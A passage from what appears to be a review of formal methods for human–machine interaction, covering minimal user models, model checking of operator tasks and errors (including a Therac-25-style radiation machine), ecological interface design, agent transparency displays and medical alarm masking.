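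The full-control condition is stricter for commands than for observations. A driver in High may expect another automatic up-shift even in H3, where none can occur. Combéfis and Pecheur consider this harmless because users do not control observations, and an observation that never comes can be seen as delayed indefinitely. The argument is sound for gear shifts but weaker for an overseer who waits for a signal before acting. If the signal can never come, the overseer may wait forever even though full control holds. Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, this would be mode confusion if the user's mental model guaranteed the signal.

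In the transmission example, states can be merged only because of the tolerance for missing observations. The standard notion of equivalence between transition systems would keep all eight states apart, because H1 cannot shift down and H3 cannot shift up. Combéfis and Pecheur's algorithm first groups states that accept the same commands, then splits any group in which one event leads to different groups. The lever moves only up in Low, both ways in Medium and only down in High, so the starting groups are the three speeds. The algorithm arrives at the same five states as Heymann and Degani.

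Full control concerns which events are possible, not which mode the machine is in. Combéfis and Pecheur therefore add a separate condition, that the user model always indicates the machine's actual mode. Neither condition implies the other, so a user can know exactly which buttons work and still be wrong about the machine's mode.

The smallest user model that meets the conditions is called a minimal mental model. The name is a little misleading, since the model describes what operators ought to know rather than what they believe.

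### When no user model is good enough

Some machines cannot be fully controlled with any user model, because the same history of commands and observations can end in states that accept different commands. A manual cannot help, because the user lacks the information to tell which state the machine is in. The designer has to change the machine or let the user observe more.

Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators*, show that hiding a single event can make full control of a machine impossible. They make a transmission's shift from L2 to L3 silent. If the driver hears one up-shift and then pushes the lever up, the transmission may be in Medium, where the driver can push the lever up again, or in High, where they can't.

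The 2009 algorithm stops on such a machine without reporting a reason. It also fails on some machines that do have a suitable user model, because compatibility between states is not always transitive. State B may be compatible with C, and C with D, while B and D differ in what follows a certain observation. If C can never produce that observation, it fits equally well with either. The designer can then choose between two minimal models, one that groups C with B and one that groups it with D.

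Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues get round both problems with automata learning. Their method uses L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown automaton by asking questions about it. A second program, the teacher, answers them from the full model of the machine. The learner first asks whether the user model should include a given sequence of events, and there are three possible answers:

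- The teacher accepts a sequence that the machine can perform, such as pushing the lever up from L1.
- It rejects a sequence with a command that is unavailable at that point, such as pulling the lever down from L1.
- It answers "don't care" if the sequence contains an observation that cannot occur at that point, such as pushing the lever up from L1 and then hearing a down-shift.

From these answers the learner builds a candidate automaton. The teacher checks that the candidate offers no command the machine lacks, even with all the "don't care" sequences included, and that it contains everything the machine can do, even with all of them left out. If either check fails, the teacher returns a counterexample and the learner tries again. One candidate for the transmission failed on two up-shifts followed by two down-shifts, which the real machine can perform. Once a candidate passes both checks,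 a final step includes or excludes the "don't care" sequences in whatever way gives the fewest states. That step is NP-complete, so it may be very slow on large models, though here it took less than a tenth of the total time.

The table gives the results for six of the models they tried.

| Machine | States in the full model | States in the smallest user model | Time by merging | Time by learning |
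|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 8 | 5 | 0.01 s | 0.09 s |
| Air conditioner | 154 | 27 | 0.18 s | 6.3 s |
| Video recorder that tracks remaining tape | 3,352 | 2 | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| Video recorder with several tape speeds | 24 | 4 | 0.05 s | 0.4 s |
| Alarm clock | 42 | 5 | failed | 0.5 s |
| Alarm clock with a wider range of times | 1,734 | 5 | failed | 31 s |

Where both methods work, they produce the same model, and neither is always faster. Learning has the practical advantage of returning a counterexample when full control is impossible, which a designer can trace back to the missing information. In the version with the silent shift, the counterexample was a sequence of nine events after which the last pull on the lever might or might not be available.

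### NASA's autopilot model

The largest application is to an autopilot modelled in ADEPT, a NASA tool for prototyping automation interfaces early in design. A designer describes the system's behaviour in logic tables and connects them to a mock-up of the controls and displays. The autopilot model has 38 logic tables and covers part of the behaviour of a Boeing 777.

In *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014) first had to extend their method, because designers think in terms of what the display shows in each state and the original method handled only events. The extension lets a user model make an action depend on the display, such as "press this button only if the screen shows that mode". A translation then turns each display reading into an ordinary observation that comes just before the action. This lets the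 existing algorithms run unchanged, but it assumes that the operator always looks at the display. The paper explicitly excludes operators who miss something because they are distracted.

The full autopilot was too large to analyse because its many variables have wide ranges of values and produce too many combinations. The team therefore simplified the data and analysed subsets of the tables. One partial model had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, and its smallest user model had 25 states and 180 transitions.

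They also found a potential mode confusion in the table that governs airspeed when the algorithm failed to generate a minimal model and returned an error trace, which the team followed by hand to the faulty behaviour in the tables. The paper does not describe the confusion further, so nothing connects it with the HOLD mode in the San Francisco crash, although that aircraft was also a 777. For details, it refers readers to Combéfis's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (2013), which tests three algorithms on examples including the autopilot.

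These results show that the method can find a problem in a model that engineers built for other purposes. They are weaker evidence about cockpit displays, because the analysis concentrated on the tables that update the autopilot's internal state, and ADEPT has separate tables that pass that state to the screen. A pilot could have a perfect 25-state model and still misread the instrument that is meant to show the current state.

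### Does minimal mean understandable?

Combéfis and Pecheur expect smaller models to be easier for users to cope with, and to lead to simpler documentation, leaner training and less confusion. The 2014 paper goes further and calls a system well designed if a relatively simple user model allows full control of it. This view has some merit, because nobody can memorise 7,680 states. If even the smallest correct model is huge, graphic design cannot make the machine simple to operate, which is a good reason to redesign the machine itself.

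A small number of states is not very reassuring. By the 2014 standard, the video recorder that tracks remaining tape is close to perfect, since two states are enough to control it. Every button works whenever the recorder is on, so the user only has to know whether it is on. Combéfis and colleagues describe the two-state result as "rather trivial". Most users would also like to know whether the recorder is recording and how much tape is left.

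The air conditioner is a stronger example. Its 27-state model leaves out the fan speed, the air swing and whether the machine is cooling at that moment. It keeps the selected temperature only because the full model makes the "up" button unavailable at the highest setting and "down" at the lowest, so a user who doesn't know the temperature can't know which buttons work. Combéfis and Pecheur point out that the designer could instead model these presses as possible but without effect. The algorithm would then drop the temperature too, even though the appliance would be unchanged and people presumably buy it to control the temperature.

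What the algorithm preserves therefore depends on what the designer has declared important. Adding temperature to the modes that the user must track would solve this problem, but noticing that it is missing requires validation.

Even with the right task, the groups may look strange. In Heymann and Degani's nine-state example, one internal state belongs to two groups, so the user model can represent it in two ways, depending on how the machine got there. They concede that their reduced models are "not necessarily intuitive or easily correlated with the underlying system", but defend them as formally correct and impossible to reduce further. Where several minimal models exist, they leave the choice to human-factors and engineering judgement. It might be sensible to consider slightly larger models too, because a driver may find eight states with a visible pattern easier to remember than five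 without one.

Minimal models also work only if the user tracks every change correctly. Suppose the transmission shifts up twice from L1 and the driver hears only one shift. The driver then believes the transmission is in L2 and expects the lever to lead to Medium, but gets High. Showing the torque mode continuously would remove the need to count, provided the driver looks at it. The proof of full control is the same whether the driver counts shifts by ear or reads an indicator, although reading the indicator is much easier.

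For an overseer, the most serious limitation of a minimal model is that it shows what to do but not why. A driver can learn from it that the lever leads to High from L3, but not what the torque modes are for. This is enough while the machine works as designed, but overseers are there partly for when it doesn't, and the algorithm merges exactly those details that make no difference in normal operation. The air conditioner's user model treats cooling and idling as the same state, yet someone who suspects a broken compressor needs to distinguish them. Ecological interface design tries to meet this need by showing the constraints behind a system's behaviour.

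None of these papers reports an experiment in which people used a minimal model, and no published study seems to have compared one with a larger but more natural alternative. The claim that smaller models reduce confusion is plausible but untested. This matters in practice because *A Formal Framework for Design and Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) proposes using the computed models to produce manuals and recovery procedures.

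In *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis (2017) say that teaching a full-control model in one step is impractical because new operators would be useless until they had mastered the whole system. They relax the full-control condition so that an operator may know only some of the commands but must still be prepared for every observation. For instance, someone who never touches a desk phone should still know that it may ring. They then split the full model into small units that operators can learn one at a time. Each unit is safe in this sense, and so is any combination of units.

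Maudoux and colleagues use the example of a simplified nuclear reactor, whose smallest full-control model breaks down into seven basic pieces. One of the resulting units teaches the operator how to start and stop the reactor, and that a pressure warning may appear while it is running. An operator who knows only this unit won't be surprised by the warning, but will have to consult the manual or a more experienced colleague to deal with it. In the model, a delay after the warning leads to an emergency shutdown. The unit leaves this out because the model treats the delay as a command that the operator can choose not to give. They acknowledge that the passage of time needs a more advanced treatment, and they leave the comparison with real training material to future work.

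## How are human tasks and human errors put into a formal model?

Proving that a device meets its specification shows how it will respond to each button, but not which buttons people will press. In their 2013 review, Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison checked a syringe pump's interface. For every pair of its 54 states, they asked how a user could get from one to the other. Even if a user can get between any two states, a nurse can still press the wrong button.

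The simplest way to include the user is to let the modelled user do anything the interface accepts. If a safety property holds even then, no sequence of button presses can violate it. But Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) point out in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* that some systems can never pass this test. For instance, a pilot can always crash an aircraft. The counterexample may then be something no pilot would do, and it gives little idea of what the pilot was trying to achieve.

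The analyst also has to model the task, which matters particularly for overseers. Wang and Pinto (2023) report in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that safety analyses have traditionally included the human operator only as a way to mitigate hazards, although operators fail too.

### Turning a task into a transition system

Human-factors engineers already write tasks down when they design procedures and training, starting from a goal and breaking it into smaller and smaller steps. The Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM) puts this breakdown into a form that a computer can translate for a model checker. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011) define EOFM precisely in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*. Goals become activities, which divide into smaller activities and finally into actions. An action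 is a single observable act, such as a key press, or a mental one, such as noting a value. Each activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing.

A doctoral thesis, Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, applies EOFM to the Baxter Ipump, a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves doses of pain medication within set limits. This is the task of entering the prescribed dose:

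| Activity | Starts when | Finishes when | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the dose | the screen asks for the dose | the screen moves on | change the value, then accept it |
| Change the value (repeats while the value is wrong) | the displayed value differs from the prescription | the two match | one or more of: change a digit, move the cursor, clear the value |
| Accept the value | the value is right | – | press Enter |

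Nine operators specify how many of an activity's parts the person must do, in what order, and whether they can overlap. At any moment, each activity or action is Ready, Executing or Done. If the person must do the parts one at a time but in any order, a part can start only if

$$(\mathit{parent}=\text{Executing})\ \land\ \bigwedge_{s}\,(s\neq\text{Executing})$$

where *s* ranges over the other parts of the same activity. In words, the larger activity is under way and the person is not busy with another part of it. The part's own starting condition must also hold. If its finishing condition already holds, it goes straight to Done, so a modelled nurse who finds the right dose on the screen skips to pressing Enter.

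A program translates all this into the language of the Symbolic Analysis Laboratory (SAL), a set of model-checking tools. The translated task runs alongside separate models of the interface, the automation, the person's mission (here, the prescription) and, where it matters, the environment. If the check succeeds, the modelled system is safe as long as people follow the task.

Sometimes a system fails even though its operator makes no error. Bolton and colleagues modelled a driver approaching a traffic light in a car with cruise control. The driver can tell that cruise control is on only because the car does not slow when the driver releases the accelerator. The specification was that the driver never runs a red light, and Bolton's thesis uses the resulting counterexample to illustrate this kind of failure.

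### Generating errors

Before 2012, analysts who wanted errors in a task model generally added them by hand, wherever an expert thought they might occur. This method misses errors nobody anticipated, so Bolton and colleagues wrote a program that replaces every action in the task with a structure that lets the modelled person perform the action, omit it, repeat it, or perform any other available action before, after or instead of it.

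These possible errors come from Erik Hollnagel's "phenotypes" of erroneous action, which classify errors by what an observer would see rather than by their cause. A counter goes up by one with each error, and the analyst sets its maximum. With a maximum of one, the modelled nurse can press Enter instead of changing the next digit, and so accept a half-entered dose. Swapping two steps takes two errors, skipping ahead and then going back. The maximum is necessary because a person who can make any number of errors can do anything, which would make the task model useless.

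The method leaves out Hollnagel's errors of timing, such as acting too early or too late, because EOFM has no clock.

### The radiation therapy machine

Bolton and colleagues tried the method on a model loosely based on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays, which need about 100 times the beam current. In X-ray mode, a spreader moves into the beam's path to weaken it and distribute it evenly. Without the spreader, the dose can be lethal. The specification rules this out:

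$$\Box\,\neg\,(\mathit{fired}\ \land\ \mathit{power}=\text{X-ray}\ \land\ \mathit{spreader}=\text{out})$$

The operator has three tasks. The first is to select the treatment by pressing X or E. The second is to check the data on the screen, pressing Enter if they match the prescribed treatment and Up to go back if they don't. The third is to wait until the screen shows that the beam is ready, then fire it by pressing B.

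With no errors allowed, the specification held. The check took 0.9 seconds and covered 1,648 states. With one error allowed, the model checker found this counterexample in 44 seconds, for a patient who needs the electron beam:

| Event | Beam power | Spreader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | not set | out |
| The operator presses X by mistake | X-ray | in |
| The operator sees the wrong data and presses Up | X-ray | in |
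| The operator presses E | X-ray, about to change | out |
| The operator checks the data and presses Enter | X-ray, about to change | out |
| The beam becomes ready and the operator presses B | X-ray, about to change | out |

The beam fires at X-ray power with no spreader in its path. The operator made one slip, noticed it and corrected it as the task prescribes. The correction is dangerous because the power takes time to change, and the machine indicates that it is ready before the change is complete. The first check found nothing because an operator who makes no errors never switches beams.

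The team also checked the original design, excluding runs in which the operator pressed X by mistake. The specification then held, so in this model no other single error can cause the accident.

The redesign changed the condition for readiness so that the beam becomes ready only once it is at the correct power. With one error allowed, the specification held across 114,708 states, and it also held with two, three and four errors. However, the model simplifies the machine by having the spreader move instantly while the power takes time to change. Because the new condition checks only the power, the proof would not cover a real machine whose spreader took longer to move than its beam power took to change.

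A modelled user free to press any key would have revealed the same hazard, since the interface accepts every key press in the table. Engineers may dismiss an accident that takes six bizarre key presses, but the task model shows that it can follow from a single corrected typing mistake, which makes it much harder to ignore. The redesigned machine would also have been worth checking with a user free to press any key, because a proof that held for any sequence of keys would not need a limit on errors.

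### How large a device can be checked?

The radiation machine has only five relevant keys and no numbers to enter. The Ipump has eight buttons, and its users enter doses, rates and delays digit by digit. Bolton's thesis reports several attempts to prove that the pump never lets patients give themselves doses without a delay between them. All of these attempts ran on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

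| Model of the pump | Modelled user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full programming procedure | presses any key | over 24 hours to prepare the model, then out of memory |
| Reduced procedure | presses any key | out of memory |
| Basic pump | presses any key | holds: 78,768,682,750 states, 129 seconds |
| Basic pump | follows the task | holds: 1,534,862,538 states, 10.6 hours |

The last two rows show that adding the task removed 98% of the states, yet made the check take almost 300 times as long. There were fewer states because a nurse who follows a procedure does far fewer things than one who presses keys at random. SAL's model checker stores whole sets of states in compact diagrams instead of listing states one by one, so its speed depends more on how regular the sets are than on how large they are. The task model added 48 variables to track the nurse's progress, which probably made the sets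 less regular.

To get any result, Bolton and Bass had to remove several features from the pump model in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*. They cut the security code, the choice of units, the priming of the tube and the initial dose that staff can stop partway. They also cut the blank screen that appears after three seconds without a key press, and the alert that sounds if someone leaves the pump half-programmed. These cuts are damaging because a human-factors engineer would want to study interruptions and forgotten steps. A simpler check of the reduced model did finish, and it showed that a nurse could program a valid prescription, but it took 5.9 hours.

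Bolton and Bass attribute most of the difficulty to the wide ranges of numbers and suggest that devices with more procedure and less arithmetic would be easier. Generated errors add to the difficulty because the number of states grows roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed. In one of Bolton and colleagues' tests, a task with only two steps, 16 available actions and up to eight errors exhausted the same amount of memory. Computers have improved since then, but a bigger machine would allow only a few more errors because the growth is exponential. The radiation case suggests that allowing even one error is worthwhile.

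### Modelling the mind behind the task

Models that generate errors by rule do not represent what causes them. The modelled operator presses X instead of E because the rules permit it, not because the keys are close together or the operator is tired. Cognitive models are meant to include the causes. In work by Blandford, Curzon and others, reviewed by Bolton and colleagues, the modelled person has goals, knowledge and beliefs (like the beliefs in Rushby's models) and chooses actions based on these and on what the interface shows. Errors result from how the person chooses. In a post-completion error, for example, someone achieves the main goal but forgets the step that should follow, such as removing the original from the photocopier after making copies. Later versions include the effects of mental load and of how noticeable a cue is.

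A cognitive model can show why an error happens, which helps a designer prevent it, but it misses any error whose mechanism nobody has modelled. Error generation covers every omission, repetition and wrong action up to the limit, including many that are psychologically unlikely. Task models are also more practical because engineers often have a task analysis already but rarely have a cognitive model. In 2012, Bolton and colleagues called for tests of all these approaches on a common system, because it was unclear how they compared in what they could find and how large a system they could handle.

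Two extensions narrow the gap. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generate errors in which a person misapplies knowledge of when to act, such as when someone stops changing the dose before it matches the prescription. In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang add probabilities. The earlier methods showed only whether an error could ever cause harm, but a hospital deciding which of ten hazards to fix first also needs to know how likely each one is.

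### Pairing proof with simulation

Simulation is another way to model people realistically. Wang and Pinto distinguish computational models of people, which can be run to see what happens in particular scenarios, from formal models, which support proofs about every scenario they cover. Simulation works better for large systems and for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or fatigue. According to Bolton and colleagues' 2013 review, formal techniques could handle no more than about half a dozen such quantities at once.

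The two therefore complement each other, and Bass, Bolton and colleagues proposed combining them in *Toward an Integrated Model Checking, Theorem Proving and Simulation Framework*. A sensible way to do this would be to let the model checker search a coarse model for paths to an accident, then simulate those paths in detail to see whether a person with realistic reaction times and workload could follow them.

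Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, work in the opposite direction and derive the formal model from a simulation. Their simulated driver runs in ACT-R, a program based on psychological theory that represents thought as a series of short cycles, typically of 50 milliseconds. In each cycle it perceives something, selects a rule and acts. The driver follows another car along a single-lane road and adjusts the acceleration *a* according to the time headway *h*, which is the gap between the cars divided by the follower's speed:

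$$\Delta a = k_1\,\Delta h + k_2\,(h-h_{\text{desired}})\,\Delta t$$

The first term responds to changes in the headway, and the second moves it towards the value the driver prefers. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set the strength of each term.

This simulation is too complex for the next stage, so the team approximated it with L*, a learning algorithm that also computes minimal user models. With headway divided into four levels, the learned driver model has 13 states and 52 transitions. The team then treated driving as a game in which the automation plays against the driver and the surroundings. The automation has a winning strategy if it can prevent a collision whatever they do. UPPAAL, a model checker that handles time, found a winning strategy with three levels of automation. The car leaves the driver alone when there is no hazard, prompts the driver to reconsider when the risk is low, and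 brakes when the risk is high. If no winning strategy exists, the designer has to give the automation either more information about the driver or more control over the car.

The proof covers one simulated driver in one situation, with some noise in the sensors, rather than "whatever the driver does", because the learned driver always responds in the same way to the same history. The formula that UPPAAL checked requires only that the car not pass the one in front before reaching its destination so, as with the school-bus rule, a car that stops for good satisfies it. When there is no hazard, the car should apply the acceleration that the driver has chosen, but in two of the three such rows in an extract from a simulation run, it speeds up although the driver chose to slow down or hold steady. A lag between decision and response might explain the difference.

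Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to run each strategy against the full ACT-R driver and use any failures to improve the learned model. They had not yet done this in the case study, and no human driver has tested the result.

### Can people be modelled this way?

Error generation produces a set of possible behaviours, not a prediction of what a particular person will do. The set only needs to be wide enough to include what people actually do. This partly answers the reasonable objection that a person may not fit into 13 states, or into any list of steps. The remaining objection is that the set may leave out some behaviours.

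The model leaves out quite a lot, including errors of timing and errors beyond the limit. The modelled person also never presses a key while the device is busy, because the translation makes them wait until the interface is ready. If they reach a situation that the task doesn't cover, the model checker stops exploring that sequence of events. Bolton and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, since a real operator might try something else, start again or give up. This omission matters most for overseers, because they step in when things go wrong.

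Researchers have compared few of these predictions with observed behaviour. The strongest evidence comes from the radiation machine, where the model checker found a hazard that closely resembles a real fault in the Therac-25. But the team knew about the Therac-25 accidents when they built the model, so this shows that the method can reproduce a known failure, not that it would have predicted one. The pump study took its tasks from the manual and training materials, not from watching nurses, and it found no problems that observation could have confirmed. Neither study checked whether operators make the generated errors, or how often.

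Other models of human behaviour have a better record, but on narrower questions. Wang and Pinto describe Fitts' law, under which the time to point at a target grows in proportion to $\log(D/W)$, where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* its width. Researchers have extended it from fingers to mice, trackballs and eye trackers. According to Hajnorouzi and colleagues, ACT-R and similar programs have passed empirical tests on a range of human-factors problems, and their own driver model is adapted from a validated one. That validation does not automatically carry over to the 13-state version. Mental workload matters more to an overseer than pointing speed, but Wang and Pinto report that it has no generally accepted formal definition and that different measures of it often disagree.

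As with Rushby's method, engineers can trust a counterexample more than a proof, because they can test it by pressing X, Up, E, Enter and B on the real machine with no patient in it.

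## Which displays help people follow what a system is doing?

The smallest correct display shows an operator which command to give next as long as the machine works as designed, but an overseer also has to notice when it doesn't. Human-factors researchers have been designing displays for this purpose since the late 1980s and have tested some of them on intended users, including reactor operators and ships' navigators.

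### Making a plant's limits visible

Control-room designers usually choose a set of possible faults and work out what an operator needs to see to diagnose each one. This method cannot help with a fault outside that set. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, regard such unanticipated events as the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They propose displays that show how a plant's measurements must relate to one another when it works properly, given its purpose, its construction and the laws of physics. A fault breaks at least one of these relationships, so an operator who can see them has a chance of spotting a fault that no designer foresaw.

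To find the constraints, an analyst describes the plant at several levels, which together form an abstraction hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, worked through a simulated plant called DURESS, in which two pumps, six valves and two heaters serve two reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, while supplying as much water from each as outside users demand. For the warmer reservoir, the five levels look roughly like this:

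| Level | What it describes | In the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | what the plant is for | enough water, at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | flows of mass and energy | water and heat that enter, stay and leave |
| Generalised function | standard processes | heating, cooling, storing and supplying water |
| Physical function | components and their settings | valves, pumps, heater |
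| Physical form | appearance and location | where each valve is and what it looks like |

Each level shows how the plant achieves what the level above describes. An operator can therefore start from the purpose at risk and look only at the parts that serve it. Similarly, someone who traces a television fault to the power supply can ignore the other circuits.

At the level of abstract function, one constraint is that water doesn't vanish. If *V* is the volume in the reservoir and *q* stands for flow,

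$$\frac{dV}{dt}=q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose 10 litres a second flow in and 7 flow out, while an automatic controller holds the level steady. No single reading looks wrong, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. But the volume should be rising by 3 litres a second, so either the reservoir leaks or a sensor is faulty. With one gauge for each sensor, the operator has to remember the equation and do the subtraction. An ecological display could draw the two flows as bars and join their ends with a line whose slope shows how fast the volume should be changing. The operator would see the problem at a glance from a sloping line next to a steady water level. The display also needs to show the energy balance, because incoming water cools the reservoir as well as filling it.

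Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate the weakness of separate gauges with a thought experiment about tying a shoe. You type commands to two robotic arms and read the positions of the arms, laces and shoe on 15 gauges. The gauges show every position, but you would find it very hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped.

Ecological interface design has three principles. Operators should be able to act directly on objects in the display. Each cue should correspond consistently to one constraint of the plant. The display should also represent the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to keep the whole network of causes in their heads while solving a problem.

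The second principle addresses an error in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators judged the amount of water in the reactor's cooling system by the level in a tank called the pressurizer. This normally worked, but not once the coolant began to boil. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the operators inferred that the pressurizer held plenty of water when it held mostly steam. A better display would have shown them directly that the coolant had reached the boiling point for its pressure.

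Such a display still shows only the constraints that an analyst has identified. In the shoe example, a reading of the tension in the lace would reveal the break, but the imaginary designer left it out. Vicente and Rasmussen reply that mass and energy are conserved whatever breaks, so a display based on their conservation remains useful in an emergency. They also argue that analysis can settle what a display should contain, leaving only its form to experiments. This seems too optimistic, because even if analysis establishes that a display includes every quantity in the mass balance, only experiments with people can show whether they use it to find leaks.

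### Ecological displays in experiments

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) ran one of the more realistic tests, comparing three displays in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. They recruited six licensed crews from the plant that the simulator copies and studied the turbine-side operators. The displays were a computerised version of the plant's original panels, an improved version with some extra graphics, and an ecological version.

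Each crew worked through six scenarios, only three of which plant procedures could resolve. An expert observer awarded points for actions that specialists had defined in advance, first during the five to ten minutes before any alarm, then while the crew dealt with the disturbance.

After an adjustment for workload, the ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm, and only in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase accounted for 12% of the variance in performance. Averaged over all conditions, the choice of display made no significant difference.

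The ecological displays showed an advantage when crews were watching for events nobody had planned for, which is when an overseer needs help most. The theory also predicted that crews would handle these faults better after the alarm, but Lau and colleagues did not find that. The study had only six crews, so the result needs replication. However, the crews came from a plant with traditional panels and had only about seven hours of training in the study, which probably put the ecological displays at a disadvantage.

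Results from other fields vary. Bennett and Flach's 2019 review, also called *Ecological Interface Design*, concludes that these displays have been remarkably successful where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. Researchers have mostly ignored work driven by people's intentions, such as information retrieval. King, Read and Salmon (2021), in *Clear and present danger?*, compared an ecological display of aviation risks with one that a large aviation company used. Their 23 participants rated the ecological display as more usable and less demanding, with large effects, but their decision accuracy and situation awareness did not differ between the two displays.

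One likely reason for the difference is that managing an airline's risks involves no equation as dependable as the conservation of water, so a display has less to show. Anyone designing an ecological display for a system that scores loan applicants would face the same problem. The King study also used a static display and a survey, which tests something quite different from watching a reactor for ten minutes. Displays called "ecological" also vary. *Ecological interface design two decades on*, a review of applications since 1992, found that the applications differ in how they use the framework's two basic components. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), discuss usability concerns and misconceptions that arose as the approach spread.

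### Showing an agent's plans and reasons

Someone overseeing a software agent that chooses its own actions needs to know the agent's plans. Chen, Barnes and colleagues developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to organise this information into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it projects and their uncertainty.

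The prompt sent to the remote assistant for the driverless car in Austin contained only a question. A level 1 display might have shown that the car was waiting and would move off if the assistant answered "No". Level 2 could have added that the car had stopped because it detected flashing red lights. Level 3 could have warned that answering "No" would probably take the car past a school bus with its stop arms out, and given the car's estimate of how likely that was.

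*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* describes a typical experiment. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with three levels of agent transparency. Chen and colleagues report that, across simulation experiments in two projects, performance improved consistently as agents became more transparent, and participants saw the transparent agents as more trustworthy.

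Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 working navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. More generally, reviews suggest that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or increasing their perceived workload.

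The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that the model helps people calibrate their trust, or trust an agent as much as it deserves. Higher ratings of trustworthiness do not establish this, because if an agent is usually right, people who trust it more will usually do better whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad. The danger is that people will accept a wrong recommendation that comes with a plausible reason, so an experiment on misplaced trust has to count how often they do.

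It is also difficult to tell whether the kind or the amount of information helps, because designers usually add each level on top of the previous ones, so a level 3 display differs from a level 1 display in both. The kind of information does seem to matter, since Daronnat et al. (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. This is encouraging for oversight because an overseer who only receives instructions has little to check them against.

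### Alarms that hide one another

Many medical devices also have audible displays that signal problems with short melodies, and when several sound at once, a listener may be unable to hear one of them. This effect, called simultaneous masking, happens because a sound makes the inner ear less sensitive to others of similar pitch. It may occur only when particular alarms overlap at a particular moment, so people who listen to a sample of combinations can easily miss it. Bolton (2024), in *A Formal Approach to Detecting and Correcting Simultaneous Masking*, reports on a project that combined a mathematical model of hearing with model checking to search every combination for masking.

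The hearing model calculates how loud a tone must be for a listener to hear it over the others:

$$P_{\text{threshold}}=P_{\text{quiet}}+\Bigl(\sum_{n}P_n^{\,\alpha}\Bigr)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0.33$$

$P_{\text{quiet}}$ is the power of the faintest tone audible at that pitch in silence, and $P_n$ is the contribution of each masking tone, which depends on its volume and its distance in pitch. With this value of α, two equal maskers contribute about eight times as much as one. Three alarms together can therefore mask a tone that no two of them would mask.

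The formal model represents each alarm as a sequence of tones and pauses that can start at any time. The model checker searches for starting times at which other alarms partly or completely mask one alarm. If it finds any, it produces a counterexample that shows exactly how the alarms overlap. According to Medical Xpress (2017), an early analysis of a patient monitor with six alarms found that each could be at least partly masked and that one high-priority alarm could be masked completely.

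Bolton's team then analysed the melodies that an international standard, IEC 60601-1-8, reserves for common medical problems, eight for high-priority alarms, eight for medium and one for low. When all the alarms are equally loud, it takes at least four others to hide a high-priority alarm completely. But the standard allows volumes to differ by 10 decibels, and two other high-priority alarms can hide the general, drug-delivery or equipment-failure alarm when it is at the quiet end of that range. Medium- and low-priority alarms could never completely hide a high-priority alarm, even when the high-priority alarm was 45 decibels quieter.

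Turning up an alarm that hospital staff keep missing makes the other alarms easier to hide. Bolton recommends keeping alarms of the same priority at about the same volume and giving them different rhythms. When the team gave each alarm its own random timing within the limits of the standard, high-priority alarms could no longer completely hide one another at any volume the team checked, but alarms could still partly hide one another as easily as before. The proof covers only the particular random timings in the model, so a manufacturer would have to check its own. The team built a desktop tool for this.

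The hearing model has a firmer basis than the models of pilots' beliefs in Rushby's work, because experimenters can measure what people hear. Bolton's team tested it in two experiments, each with 28 nursing students, who judged whether a given alarm sound was present among others. The students missed about a third of the sounds that the model predicted they could hear, and almost half of those it predicted would be masked. When the sound was absent, they still reported hearing it about 30% of the time, with or without masking.

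Masking clearly makes an alarm harder to hear, but the figures seem too weak to support Bolton's conclusion that it can make alarms inaudible. Bolton compares the higher miss rate with random guessing. If the students had heard nothing of the masked sounds, though, they should have reported them about as often as absent ones, roughly 30% of the time, and they reported just over half. The students also missed many unmasked sounds in a quiet laboratory, so a hospital could eliminate masking and still have alarms that nurses miss.

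### What overseers ask for

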